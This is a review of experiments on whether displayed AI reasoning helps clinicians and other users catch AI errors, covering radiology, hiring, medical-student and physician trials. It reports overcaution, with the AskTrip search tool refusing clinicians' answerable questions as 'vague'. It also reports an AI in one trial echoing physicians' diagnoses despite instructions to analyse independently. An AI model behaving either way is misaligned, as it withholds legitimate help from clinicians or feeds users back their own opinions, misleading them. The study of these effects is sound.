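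One case shows how the formats differed. A 59-year-old woman had a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years. Scans revealed a mass in the eye socket and widespread disease in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that begins inside the eye. In its short answer, GPT-4 suggested a cancer that had spread, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma, but its list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma. In the step-by-step version, it named melanoma and gave six reasons for that diagnosis.

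One of the six was faulty. GPT-4 headed it "Pathological Confirmation", but the case gives no laboratory result. It mentions only that surgeons had removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. A radiologist could have noticed this and still rightly accepted the diagnosis.

The group with step-by-step explanations did best. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), or about two and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list produced a statistically significant improvement over no AI.

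This result is encouraging for supporters of reasoning displays. The participants were experienced radiologists, and the investigators judged that standard textbook knowledge was enough for 80% of the cases, so the participants were well placed to check GPT-4's steps against what they knew. They also rated the AI's helpfulness about equally in all three advice groups, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from a preference for one format.

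### Where the gain came from

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. If they are right, the group shown step-by-step explanations should have rejected wrong advice more often than the group shown only the diagnosis. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first item on its list.

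| GPT-4's advice | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists overrode a wrong diagnosis 69.6% of the time when GPT-4 gave a step-by-step explanation, and between 69.4% and 75.0% of the time when it gave only a diagnosis. The explanations therefore didn't help them reject more of GPT-4's errors. They look helpful in this respect only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed most of the time even when the first one was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues counted any different diagnosis as an override, so a radiologist who rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis may still have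 given a wrong one.

The clearest advantage of step-by-step explanations over the bare diagnosis was that radiologists accepted correct advice more often, especially when the explanation was faulty. They followed a right diagnosis 94.0% of the time when its explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it didn't. If they had been judging the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning, they would probably have done the opposite. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the flaws in the text, as a radiologist could have done in the melanoma case. A detailed explanation may also have reassured them whether or not it was correct.

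This comparison could hide a real benefit. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step version and five in the bare version. The four may have been harder, and if so, the step-by-step group did well to reject the wrong advice about as often as the other group did. Because the rates were close to equal, the figures also don't support critics' claim that a fluent explanation makes people accept more errors than a bare answer does.

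GPT-4 was also right more often when it explained its steps (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%), a difference of one case in 20. That extra case would account for 5 of the 7.2 points if every radiologist shown the steps solved it and nobody shown only the diagnosis did. It probably accounts for less, since some radiologists would have solved it without help.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the bare-diagnosis group. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases the groups scored 94.0% and 89.6%, and they found no significant effect of the step-by-step explanations.

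The second analysis is also inconclusive. The percentages and group sizes fit a subset of only eight cases, and the investigators note that this subset leaves out cases where the AI's help made more difference. Even the radiologists without AI got 77.6% of the subset right, and the groups with advice did so well that the advice must have been mostly correct, so the analysis provides little evidence about how people respond to the AI's errors.

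Other checks weakened the result further. After the investigators adjusted for the radiologists' experience, skills and familiarity with AI, the advantage over the bare diagnosis was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081). The paper prints the same estimate, interval and P value for a second comparison in the same paragraph, so one of the two is probably a misprint. When the investigators adjusted instead for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. The step-by-step texts averaged 189 words and the bare ones 63, so the groups also differed in how much they had to read. Length alone can't explain the result, though, because the lists of five were the longest, at 209 words, and the radiologists who saw them did worse.

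GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. When a tool is right four times out of five and its users do worse than that without it, following it more often will tend to raise their scores. The explanations could have raised scores by persuading radiologists to follow GPT-4 more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. With a less accurate tool, the same effect would lower their scores. Explanations have failed to help clinicians in other experiments, and one possible reason is that the proportion of correct advice was different.

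The experiment also tested only displays of the AI's reasoning. As in most experiments on explanations, the investigators supplied the cases, so the results don't show whether radiologists would notice when an AI misread their own questions.

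## The case that displayed reasoning persuades whether or not it is right

GPT-4's explanations may have raised the radiologists' scores simply by making them agree with the model more often. Critics of reasoning displays think explanations usually work this way. In their view, readers treat an explanation as a reason to agree, which makes them more likely to accept the answer whether or not it is right.

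Their argument starts from a language model's ability to write fluent reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. For the patient on dialysis, a tool that had dropped the word "dialysis" could explain that atrial fibrillation lets clots form in the heart, that blood thinners prevent such clots and that three large trials found fewer strokes in patients who took the drug. Every step is true, so a clinician who checked them all would find no mistake and might feel surer of an answer that ignored her patient's dialysis.

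An explanation also adds less evidence than it seems to. If the tool's reasons come from the same reading of the case as its answer, a clinician who trusts the answer more because of them is counting the same evidence twice. She learns something new only if she tests the reasons against her own knowledge. Even if some clinicians do this, the critics' argument holds if explanations increase agreement with the tool more than they improve checking.

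### A hiring task with 752 people

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use what they know when an AI shows its reasoning. In the study, 752 people recruited online played hiring managers. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education and another for experience. In the second half of the task, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. A formula invented for the study determined who should be hired. Participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had to infer the pattern from ten past hiring decisions.

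For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores, for experience and education. For the other 20, participants also had a third score, for personality fit, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI lacked it. This score had the largest weight in the formula, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. The investigators chose the weights so that the AI would do better than people who had only two scores and worse than people who had all three. Participants therefore had good reason to overrule the AI more often in the second half.

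Participants judged each candidate twice, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision and got no feedback between candidates. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

In one example, the AI advised against a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. It reasoned that the company had already rejected someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. The comparison is sensible if only those two scores are known. But under the formula, two extra points for personality fit make up for three missing points of education, so a participant who could see a high score for fit had a good reason to disregard the argument.

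| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first half | Agreement with the AI, second half | Gain in accuracy between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Agreement with the AI fell and accuracy rose in all three groups, so all three used the extra information, but the groups that saw the AI's reasoning used that information less. Three paragraphs of reasoning affected agreement about as much as one, so shortening the display would probably not have solved the problem.

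The smaller gains do not prove that people who saw reasoning ended up less accurate. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made participants slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, and a higher starting point leaves less room to improve. The agreement rates in the second half are a more direct comparison of the groups, but they combine agreement with right recommendations and agreement with wrong ones.

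The displayed reasoning was also more one-sided than the model's original text. Chen and colleagues note that raw reasoning often contains doubts and inconsistencies, which could warn a reader. Because the raw text was too long to show, they had a language model rewrite it. The instructions for the extensive version asked for three reasons that supported the final decision, written as if the author were still thinking it through. The instructions for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". In effect, participants read an argument for the answer, presented as the thinking that led to it. The result is relevant to AI products because they often show condensed reasoning too. A display that kept the model's doubts might have a different effect.

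### Why deciding first did not prevent this

People may rely too much on an AI because they let it do the thinking, or because they start from its answer and adjust too little. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations by asking for an independent decision before each recommendation, but displayed reasoning still increased agreement with the AI.

A participant who decides first has an answer of her own, but she still has to choose between it and the AI's. If the AI gives reasons, she is comparing an explained answer with one she may never have justified even to herself, since nobody asked her to write down her reasons. Without feedback, she also couldn't discover that her judgement had become better than the AI's. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It also had no group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have weakened the effect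 without removing it.

Telling participants what the AI lacked did not remove the effect either. This matters for clinical search because a clinician knows things the tool doesn't, such as details of her patient and what she meant by her question. If displayed reasoning leads people to underuse what only they know, a page of reasoning might draw her attention away from a misreading shown a few lines above. The hiring experiment can't show whether this happens, because the AI always answered the question the participants were working on.

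### Right and wrong advice for medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined right and wrong AI advice separately. In their experiment, 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Wuhan, China, each answered 15 questions from a bank used for medical teaching and examinations, for 3,855 decisions in total. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the whole bank. The students had averaged 61.7% in an earlier test without AI.

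Every question had five possible answers, and the student divided 100 percentage points among them according to how likely she thought each was. She then saw the AI's advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded her most for reporting what she believed. Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the percentage she put on the correct answer, so a rise from 60% to 70% may mean she gave the same answer with more confidence.

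Half of the students received advice with a short explanation, and the other half received only the advice. When the advice was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%.

An earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in both its abstract and its introduction. The introduction also gives an overall improvement of 3.2 points, but with the AI right 73% of the time, that gain and loss would produce an improvement of only about 1.9. The effects in the draft's tables do produce 3.2 or 3.3 and are close to those in the newer version, so the newer figures are probably the right ones.

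The results depend heavily on whether the student had already found the correct answer. The next table shows the average percentage on the correct answer at each stage.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Before the advice | After advice alone | After advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
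| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped most when they led a student to abandon a wrong answer, and did the most harm when the student had been right and the AI was wrong. These students, too, had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, but that did not protect them from being misled by it.

However, the recommendation did more damage than the explanation. Wrong advice without reasons cut the students' belief in a correct first answer by about 44 points, and adding an explanation cut it by another 14. A developer who removed only the explanations would leave most of the problem in place.

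### The Bayesian model

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model based on Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose a student thinks answer B has a 30% chance of being right, and the AI then recommends B. In the model, the AI is assumed to be right 73% of the time and its errors to fall evenly on the four other options, so it picks each wrong answer 6.75% of the time.

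In 1,000 cases like this, B would be right in 300, and the AI would recommend it in 219 of them. B would be wrong in the other 700, and the AI would recommend it in about 47. Of the 266 cases in which the AI recommends B, it is therefore right in 219, or 82%. The student should raise her estimate from 30% to 82%. In symbols, if p is her first estimate for the recommended answer, her new estimate should be:

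0.73p ÷ (0.73p + 0.0675(1 − p))

Khanna and colleagues then multiply the weight of the advice by a persuasiveness factor, which grows with the perceived quality of the explanation and the reader's susceptibility to explanations. If the factor is 2, the student behaves as though the AI had correctly recommended B in 438 cases instead of 219, and her estimate rises to 90%. That estimate would be correct if the AI were right about 84% of the time. The explanation works like an exaggerated claim about the AI's accuracy, and it moves her towards the recommended answer by the same amount whether that answer is right or wrong.

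The model depends on the assumption that explanations are equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. In the earlier draft, Khanna and colleagues contrast this with research on people who explain their answers to one another. Those explanations favoured the spread of accurate information, mainly because people explained correct answers more richly. A language model can explain a wrong answer just as richly. That makes the assumption plausible, but it is still an assumption, and a reader who knows the subject may find one explanation much weaker than another.

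The investigators ran the formula backwards to calculate how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate. The abstract stresses that this is 15.2 points above its true accuracy. But students who saw no explanation treated it as 83.9% accurate, so about 11 of the 15 points did not come from explanations. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the figure from 75.8% to 79.2%.

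Comparing these figures with 73% is also a little unfair to the students. The instructions reproduced in the earlier draft gave the AI's accuracy only as above 70%, so assuming 80% was consistent with them. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two groups, because both had the same instructions.

Explanations also raised students' confidence at least as much when the AI's advice was wrong as when it was right. The investigators scored confidence from 0.2, for a student who spread her points evenly, to 1, for one who put them all on a single answer. According to the earlier draft, explanations raised the average from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong.

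Some students saw probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected this to make them more cautious. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in this format and by 3.1 points with a single recommendation, so they conclude that expressing uncertainty makes the harm worse. But their table suggests that showing probabilities helped and that the explanation took away much of the benefit. After wrong advice with an explanation, students who saw probabilities put 11.6% on the correct answer, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation.

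The 3.1-point loss was not statistically significant. This weakens the case against ordinary clinical tools, which usually give one answer with reasons.

### How accurate the AI must be

Explanations raise accuracy on average if the gains from right advice outweigh the losses from wrong advice. The break-even point is the accuracy at which the two are equal:

break-even accuracy = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

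With a gain of 6.3 points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.9 when it is wrong, the break-even accuracy is 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. The earlier abstract's figures, a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6, put it at about 52%. ChatGPT-4o, at 73% accuracy, was well above both thresholds. At that accuracy, the newer figures imply an average improvement of 3.3 points.

This calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but people who use a poor tool for a while may learn to distrust it and its explanations. The threshold also differs greatly between the groups of students. When a student's first answer was wrong, explanations would help on balance if the AI were right more than about 9% of the time. When the first answer was right, the gain was 0.6 points and the loss 14.4, so the AI would have to be right 96% of the time.

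Other experiments could produce a very different threshold. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If correct explanations had no benefit, showing explanations would lower accuracy overall unless the AI was always right. However, a trial of this size can easily miss a small benefit.

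### Flawed reasons and confident wording

If explanations worked only by persuading people, their quality would hardly matter. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested this with factual questions that needed no special knowledge. They recruited 68 people online and gave each of them six questions to enter. The AI answered with step-by-step reasoning, which contained a deliberate flaw in half of the cases. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

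One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answered no, even in the flawed version, where its reasoning first placed Miami in California and then on the Atlantic.

Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The flaws did reduce acceptance, contrary to the simplest version of the persuasion argument, but the AI's closing sentence mattered at least as much. They accepted 96% of answers when the AI ended by expressing certainty, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt. Each ending appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so it was no guide to whether the reasoning was right.

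The study shows little about whether people stop wrong answers. The answer about Miami is right in both versions, so a participant who rejected it because of the flaw rejected a correct answer. Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, but no group saw answers without reasoning, so they could not establish this or whether reasoning increased acceptance at all.

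They also compared showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay, and only when the participant clicked a button. They found no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so they could have missed a moderate one.

In written comments, many participants said they read the reasoning to check its logic. Some also found it reassuring on subjects they knew little about, where they were least able to check it.

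### Replies to the persuasion argument

One objection is that the participants were not experts. About 60% of those in the hiring task reported hiring experience, but it could not help them choose the right candidates because the formula was artificial. Chen and colleagues accept that doctors might be less susceptible because they trust their own knowledge, or more susceptible if the AI uses the authoritative language of their field. Khanna's medical students knew the subject but were still in training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay users did.

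The effects are also modest. Agreement with the AI rose by about four points, or roughly one more candidate per participant in the second half of the hiring task.

Explanations also don't always make clinicians accept more wrong answers. Spitzer's radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. An older experiment, described in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below what they achieved without AI, or 9.1 points below when they also saw what the model had based its prediction on. One model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat. Such explanations helped only a little, even though they pointed to the flaw. Perhaps they did no harm because they showed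 what the model had used without arguing for the diagnosis.

The most important reply is that relying more on a good adviser is usually sensible. ChatGPT-4o scored about 12 points higher than the students scored without it, so following it more often should reduce their errors overall, even if they accept more of its mistakes. A hospital that considered only the total number of errors would have a good reason to show the explanations.

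### What the average can hide

Anyone who defends explanations this way gives up the original reason for showing them, which was to help clinicians catch errors. If the only benefit is that users follow the AI more often, they would do better still by following it every time. In Khanna's experiment, the most accurate group saw a single recommendation with an explanation and averaged 72.1%. A student who always put all her points on the AI's answer could have expected about 73%.

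A hospital keeps a clinician in charge because she will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong. The averages in Khanna's experiment imply that students were right when the AI was wrong in about one decision in twelve, and nearly all the harm from explanations fell on those decisions. Students who saw the wrong advice without an explanation still put 35.7% on the correct answer, while those who saw an explanation put 21.3% on it, about two-fifths less. The overall improvement of 3.3 points doesn't show this loss because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

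A more accurate AI would raise the average further. If the gain and the loss stayed the same and the AI were right 95% of the time, explanations would improve overall accuracy by 5.7 points, even though users would be no better at noticing the remaining errors. A developer who measured only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the display had become a better safeguard.

Averages also count all errors as equally serious. At 73% accuracy, explanations would have no net benefit if a point lost to wrong advice did about three and a half times as much harm as a point gained from right advice did good. A ratio that high could easily occur in medicine. Right advice might move a doctor from an adequate antibiotic to a slightly better one, while wrong advice might lead her to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

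The hiring task shows another limit of the argument from averages. In the second half of the task, participants had information that could make them better judges than the AI, so there was no longer a general case for relying on it more. A clinician may be in the same position even with a very accurate tool, for example if she asks about a child and it answers about adults.

Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident, or only to less competent users. In the earlier draft, they use a simulation, not a trial, to estimate that these policies would improve accuracy by 3.8 and 4.0 points, against 3.2 for showing explanations to everyone, but the differences are smaller than the margins of error. They also value universal explanations at $1.76 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses and a cost of $11,000 per error. With a 3.2-point improvement,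 those numbers give about $176 billion, so the draft's money figures are not reliable. Even if the policies worked as predicted, users would still see the AI's recommendation, which misled the students more than the explanations did.

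## The case for displays that require a response

Clinicians often won't read what a tool shows them, though supporters and critics of explanations both assume they will. AskTrip, for example, puts the account of its nine steps behind a button. A clinician who never clicks it learns nothing from the account, and one who clicks and skims may feel reassured just by the amount of detail. A third view is therefore that a display clinicians can ignore changes little. To prompt a real check, the tool has to make them confirm its reading of the question, correct it or choose between readings. Researchers call such required steps cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that they can reduce overreliance.

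Requiring a response isn't enough by itself, since explanations still swayed the participants in the hiring task and the medical students in Wuhan after they had committed to their own answers. But those people were judging reasoning, while a clinician who confirms a reading only has to know what she meant, so the third view is more plausible for interpretation displays. The kind of response also matters, because correcting a sentence is stronger evidence that she read it than clicking "OK", which she can do without reading anything.

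### The questions AskTrip refused

In its April 2026 review of about fifty refused questions, Trip Database found that AskTrip had told most of these users their question was vague. Yet the tool's suggested rewrite was often the same question with the typing errors corrected, which showed that it could have answered the original. Trip concluded that AskTrip was assessing how well clinicians wrote, when it should have assessed whether it could safely infer what they wanted.

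Trip proposes that AskTrip accept well-formed questions directly. If a question was messy but clinically meaningful, the tool would show a one-line restatement of it and then answer. It would refuse or ask for clarification only if the question wasn't clinical, the language was unsupported or the intent was unclear, and it would tell the clinician the actual reason.

One of the refused questions shows how much a silent rewrite could lose. It was full of typing errors and asked for the best treatment for an 83-year-old man with high systolic blood pressure (the pressure when the heart beats) but a diastolic pressure (the pressure between beats) of only 66 to 70. Drugs usually lower both, so the low diastolic pressure makes the decision difficult. If the tool silently tidied the question into "What is the best treatment for high blood pressure in an 83-year-old man?", it would correct the spelling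 but leave out the diastolic pressure. A refusal would annoy the doctor, but she would know she had no answer.

Trip's proposal doesn't make clear whether the clinician has to respond. Trip writes that she "can correct us if we got it wrong", so she could ignore the line and read on. But the post then describes "the slight friction of confirming our interpretation" as the downside of doing this safely, which suggests that she must approve the reading. Only a display that requires her approval fits the third view.

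AskTrip already had a design that required a choice, but only for questions it refused. Trip Database's *From rejection to guidance* (2025) describes how users whose questions were refused would get feedback and several alternative questions, and could click one to start the search. Clinicians whose questions AskTrip accepted but misread got no such choice, even though they were shown a wrong answer. Trip gives no figures on how often users pick an alternative or whether it matches what they meant.

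### Five designs, in order of effort

The table shows how a tool might handle the question about the 83-year-old man. The examples are invented, and his diastolic pressure is deliberately left out of the restatement.

| Design | What the clinician sees or does |
|---|---|
| One-line restatement | She sees "I've read your question as: what is the best treatment for high blood pressure in an 83-year-old man?" above the answer |
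| Editable restatement | She sees the same line in a text box and can add "with a diastolic pressure of 66–70" |
| Choice of readings | She chooses between "which drug to start", "what pressure to aim for" and "whether to treat him at all" |
| Clarifying question | She answers "Is he already taking any drugs for blood pressure?" before the tool searches |
| Own judgement first | She types what she would do, such as "start a low dose of amlodipine", and then sees the answer |

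A one-line restatement can expose a wrong topic, a wrong category or a dropped detail if the doctor reads it, but not an ambiguity in her own words. Another refused question was "immunotherapy in TNBC" (triple-negative breast cancer). A restatement such as "What is the evidence for immunotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer?" would look right both to a doctor whose patient is waiting for surgery and to one whose patient's cancer has spread, though they need different evidence. The line takes a few seconds to read, and she can skip it.

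An editable restatement exposes the same misreadings and makes them easier to repair, because the clinician can add the missing words instead of trying to correct a finished answer. If the tool waits for her approval before it searches, she loses a few seconds on every question. If it answers first, she loses time only when she has to correct the restatement and wait for a second search, but by then she may have read a fluent answer to the wrong question.

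Offering a choice of readings suits ambiguous or compound questions. If AskTrip had listed the three meanings of the achondroplasia question, the asker would have seen at once that they differed. The list needs a "none of these" option in case it omits what she meant. It also works poorly for catching dropped details, because all three options in the table would still make sense to her if the tool had dropped the diastolic pressure.

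A clinician shown several possible readings of her question has more to read than if she were shown one, but a short list may not put clinicians off. Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial in which physicians who saw two, three or four suitable treatments were more likely to move away from the existing plan, contrary to an older finding that extra options push doctors towards the default. The effect was much stronger for a repeat opioid prescription than in the trial's other scenario. However, these physicians were choosing between treatments, whereas a doctor choosing between readings of her own question already knows which one she wants.

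A clarifying question can draw out facts that the clinician never typed. Trip Database recommends this for the question that compared sexual and reproductive rights across countries, where it would have been more useful to ask first which countries and rights the user meant. But the tool has to detect that something is unclear, so it won't ask about a question it has confidently misread. Asking also delays the answer, and a search tool that asked as often as the model in the hospital-records study would delay about one answer in four.

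Recording her own judgement first takes the most effort and tests the tool's reading only indirectly, because she compares its answer with her plan. If the tool loses the diastolic pressure but still recommends amlodipine, she won't notice the error. But this design can expose errors unrelated to how the tool read the question, such as a wrong dose. It requires her to have a judgement to record, and clinicians often search because they don't have one.

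### Answering before the AI does

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the last design. In the trial, 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

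Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave them its analysis and a table of agreements, disagreements and criticisms of each diagnosis. They then had to revise or explicitly keep their answers.

| | Average score |
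|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physicians who answered before seeing the AI did no better than those who saw it first. Those who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

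This doesn't refute the third view, because the AI alone outscored physicians with ordinary resources by 12 points. Physicians who had committed to an answer may have kept it more often, which lowers the average score when the AI is usually better. Keeping their answer would help when the AI is wrong, but the investigators planted no errors, so the trial didn't measure how often physicians catch them. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician consulted the AI and rose in 52.

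The rise from 75% to 82% is also hard to credit to the AI alone. The same 43 people produced both scores, before and after using the AI, so a second look at the case could explain part of the gain. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of the model found no significant benefit. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, and neither group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot.

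Asking for the physician's judgement first also seems to have influenced the AI's own analysis. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received those diagnoses and in 3% when it hadn't. The sample came from only two of the written cases, but the gap is very large. A search tool that receives a doctor's provisional plan could likewise return her own opinion with references attached. Developers could avoid this by withholding her answer from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

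In one exchange in the trial, a physician corrected something close to a misreading. The AI said that a patient had a fever, and the physician objected that the case description did not say so. The patient had felt feverish, but the measured temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold, and the AI conceded the point. The physician caught this by comparing the AI's summary with the case description. No required step had prompted her to do so, because she was in the group that saw the AI's analysis first.

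### A traffic light that physicians could ignore

The strong version of the third view predicts that a display without a required response will change little. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The investigators had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

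The trial's comparison group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues, described in the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The first, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a coloured signal beside each recommendation, based on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident. The physicians practised in Pakistan and had at least ten hours of training in using large language models.

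The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) on a scale covering all of their diagnostic reasoning, so a display that requires no response can still improve decisions. Unlike an explanation from the model that gave the advice, the cues drew on other models' assessments of whether the advice was sound, and they showed the physicians which cases deserved attention.

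The headline score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show separately how often physicians rejected errors and how often they accepted good advice. The signal may also work less well outside the trial. Other models might easily detect an error that an investigator inserted, but they could share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green. A misreading could also produce a green light. If all three models receive only the tidied question about the 83-year-old man, they may all assign high confidence to an answer that ignores his diastolic pressure.

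Clinicians seem to need some kind of help catching the AI's errors when consulting it is optional. In an earlier trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. About 70% did, and those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none.

### Example X-rays in place of an explanation

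A tool can also help clinicians check its answer without arguing for it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested this with chest X-rays. Next to the AI's diagnosis, they showed four X-rays from other patients in whom physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. If the AI diagnosed a collapsed lung, the physician could compare her patient's X-ray with four confirmed examples.

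Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays. Each saw three with no AI, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional map of the regions that had influenced it, and three with the diagnosis and the examples. The investigators chose the images so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
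|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and highlighted regions | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples work best. Their advantage over showing the diagnosis alone is 5 points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. The physicians did about as badly on those X-rays without any AI, probably because the images were harder to interpret.

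The design may be part of the reason. All four examples show the diagnosis the AI proposed. They remind the physician what a collapsed lung looks like, but if the patient has fluid around the lung instead, she has no examples of that to compare. Examples of the two most likely diagnoses would give her a better chance to notice the mistake. Solomon and colleagues also did not require any comparison. They asked participants for a diagnosis but not whether they agreed with the AI, so a hurried participant could skip the examples.

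The examples appeared to help most when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis. In those cases, accuracy was about 30% with examples, 15% with the diagnosis only and 10% with the highlighted regions. These figures come from a small part of the data, and 30% is still low. But they suggest that physicians who are unsure may use the examples without being required to.

### Time, dislike and habit

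Critics object that required responses take time, that people dislike them and that confirming soon becomes a reflex. Everett and colleagues found that physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the AI's output first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is a lot in a ten-minute appointment, but those physicians were writing out a full diagnostic analysis, and approving a one-line restatement would take far less time.

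All six of those participants were in the group that had to answer first. Some had pasted in only the case and left out their own answers, so about one in seven in that group did not always follow the required steps, even though they were supervised and paid. This fits a claim in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and generative AI, that users defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, a demanding design meant to prevent deference could make busy clinicians defer more.

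The trial gives little support to the objection that people dislike these designs. Of those who had to answer first, 98% enjoyed working with the tool and 95% would use it in their daily job, almost the same as in the other group. However, the participants had volunteered for a study of AI, and people who enjoy an hour of interesting cases may not accept an extra step in every search for years.

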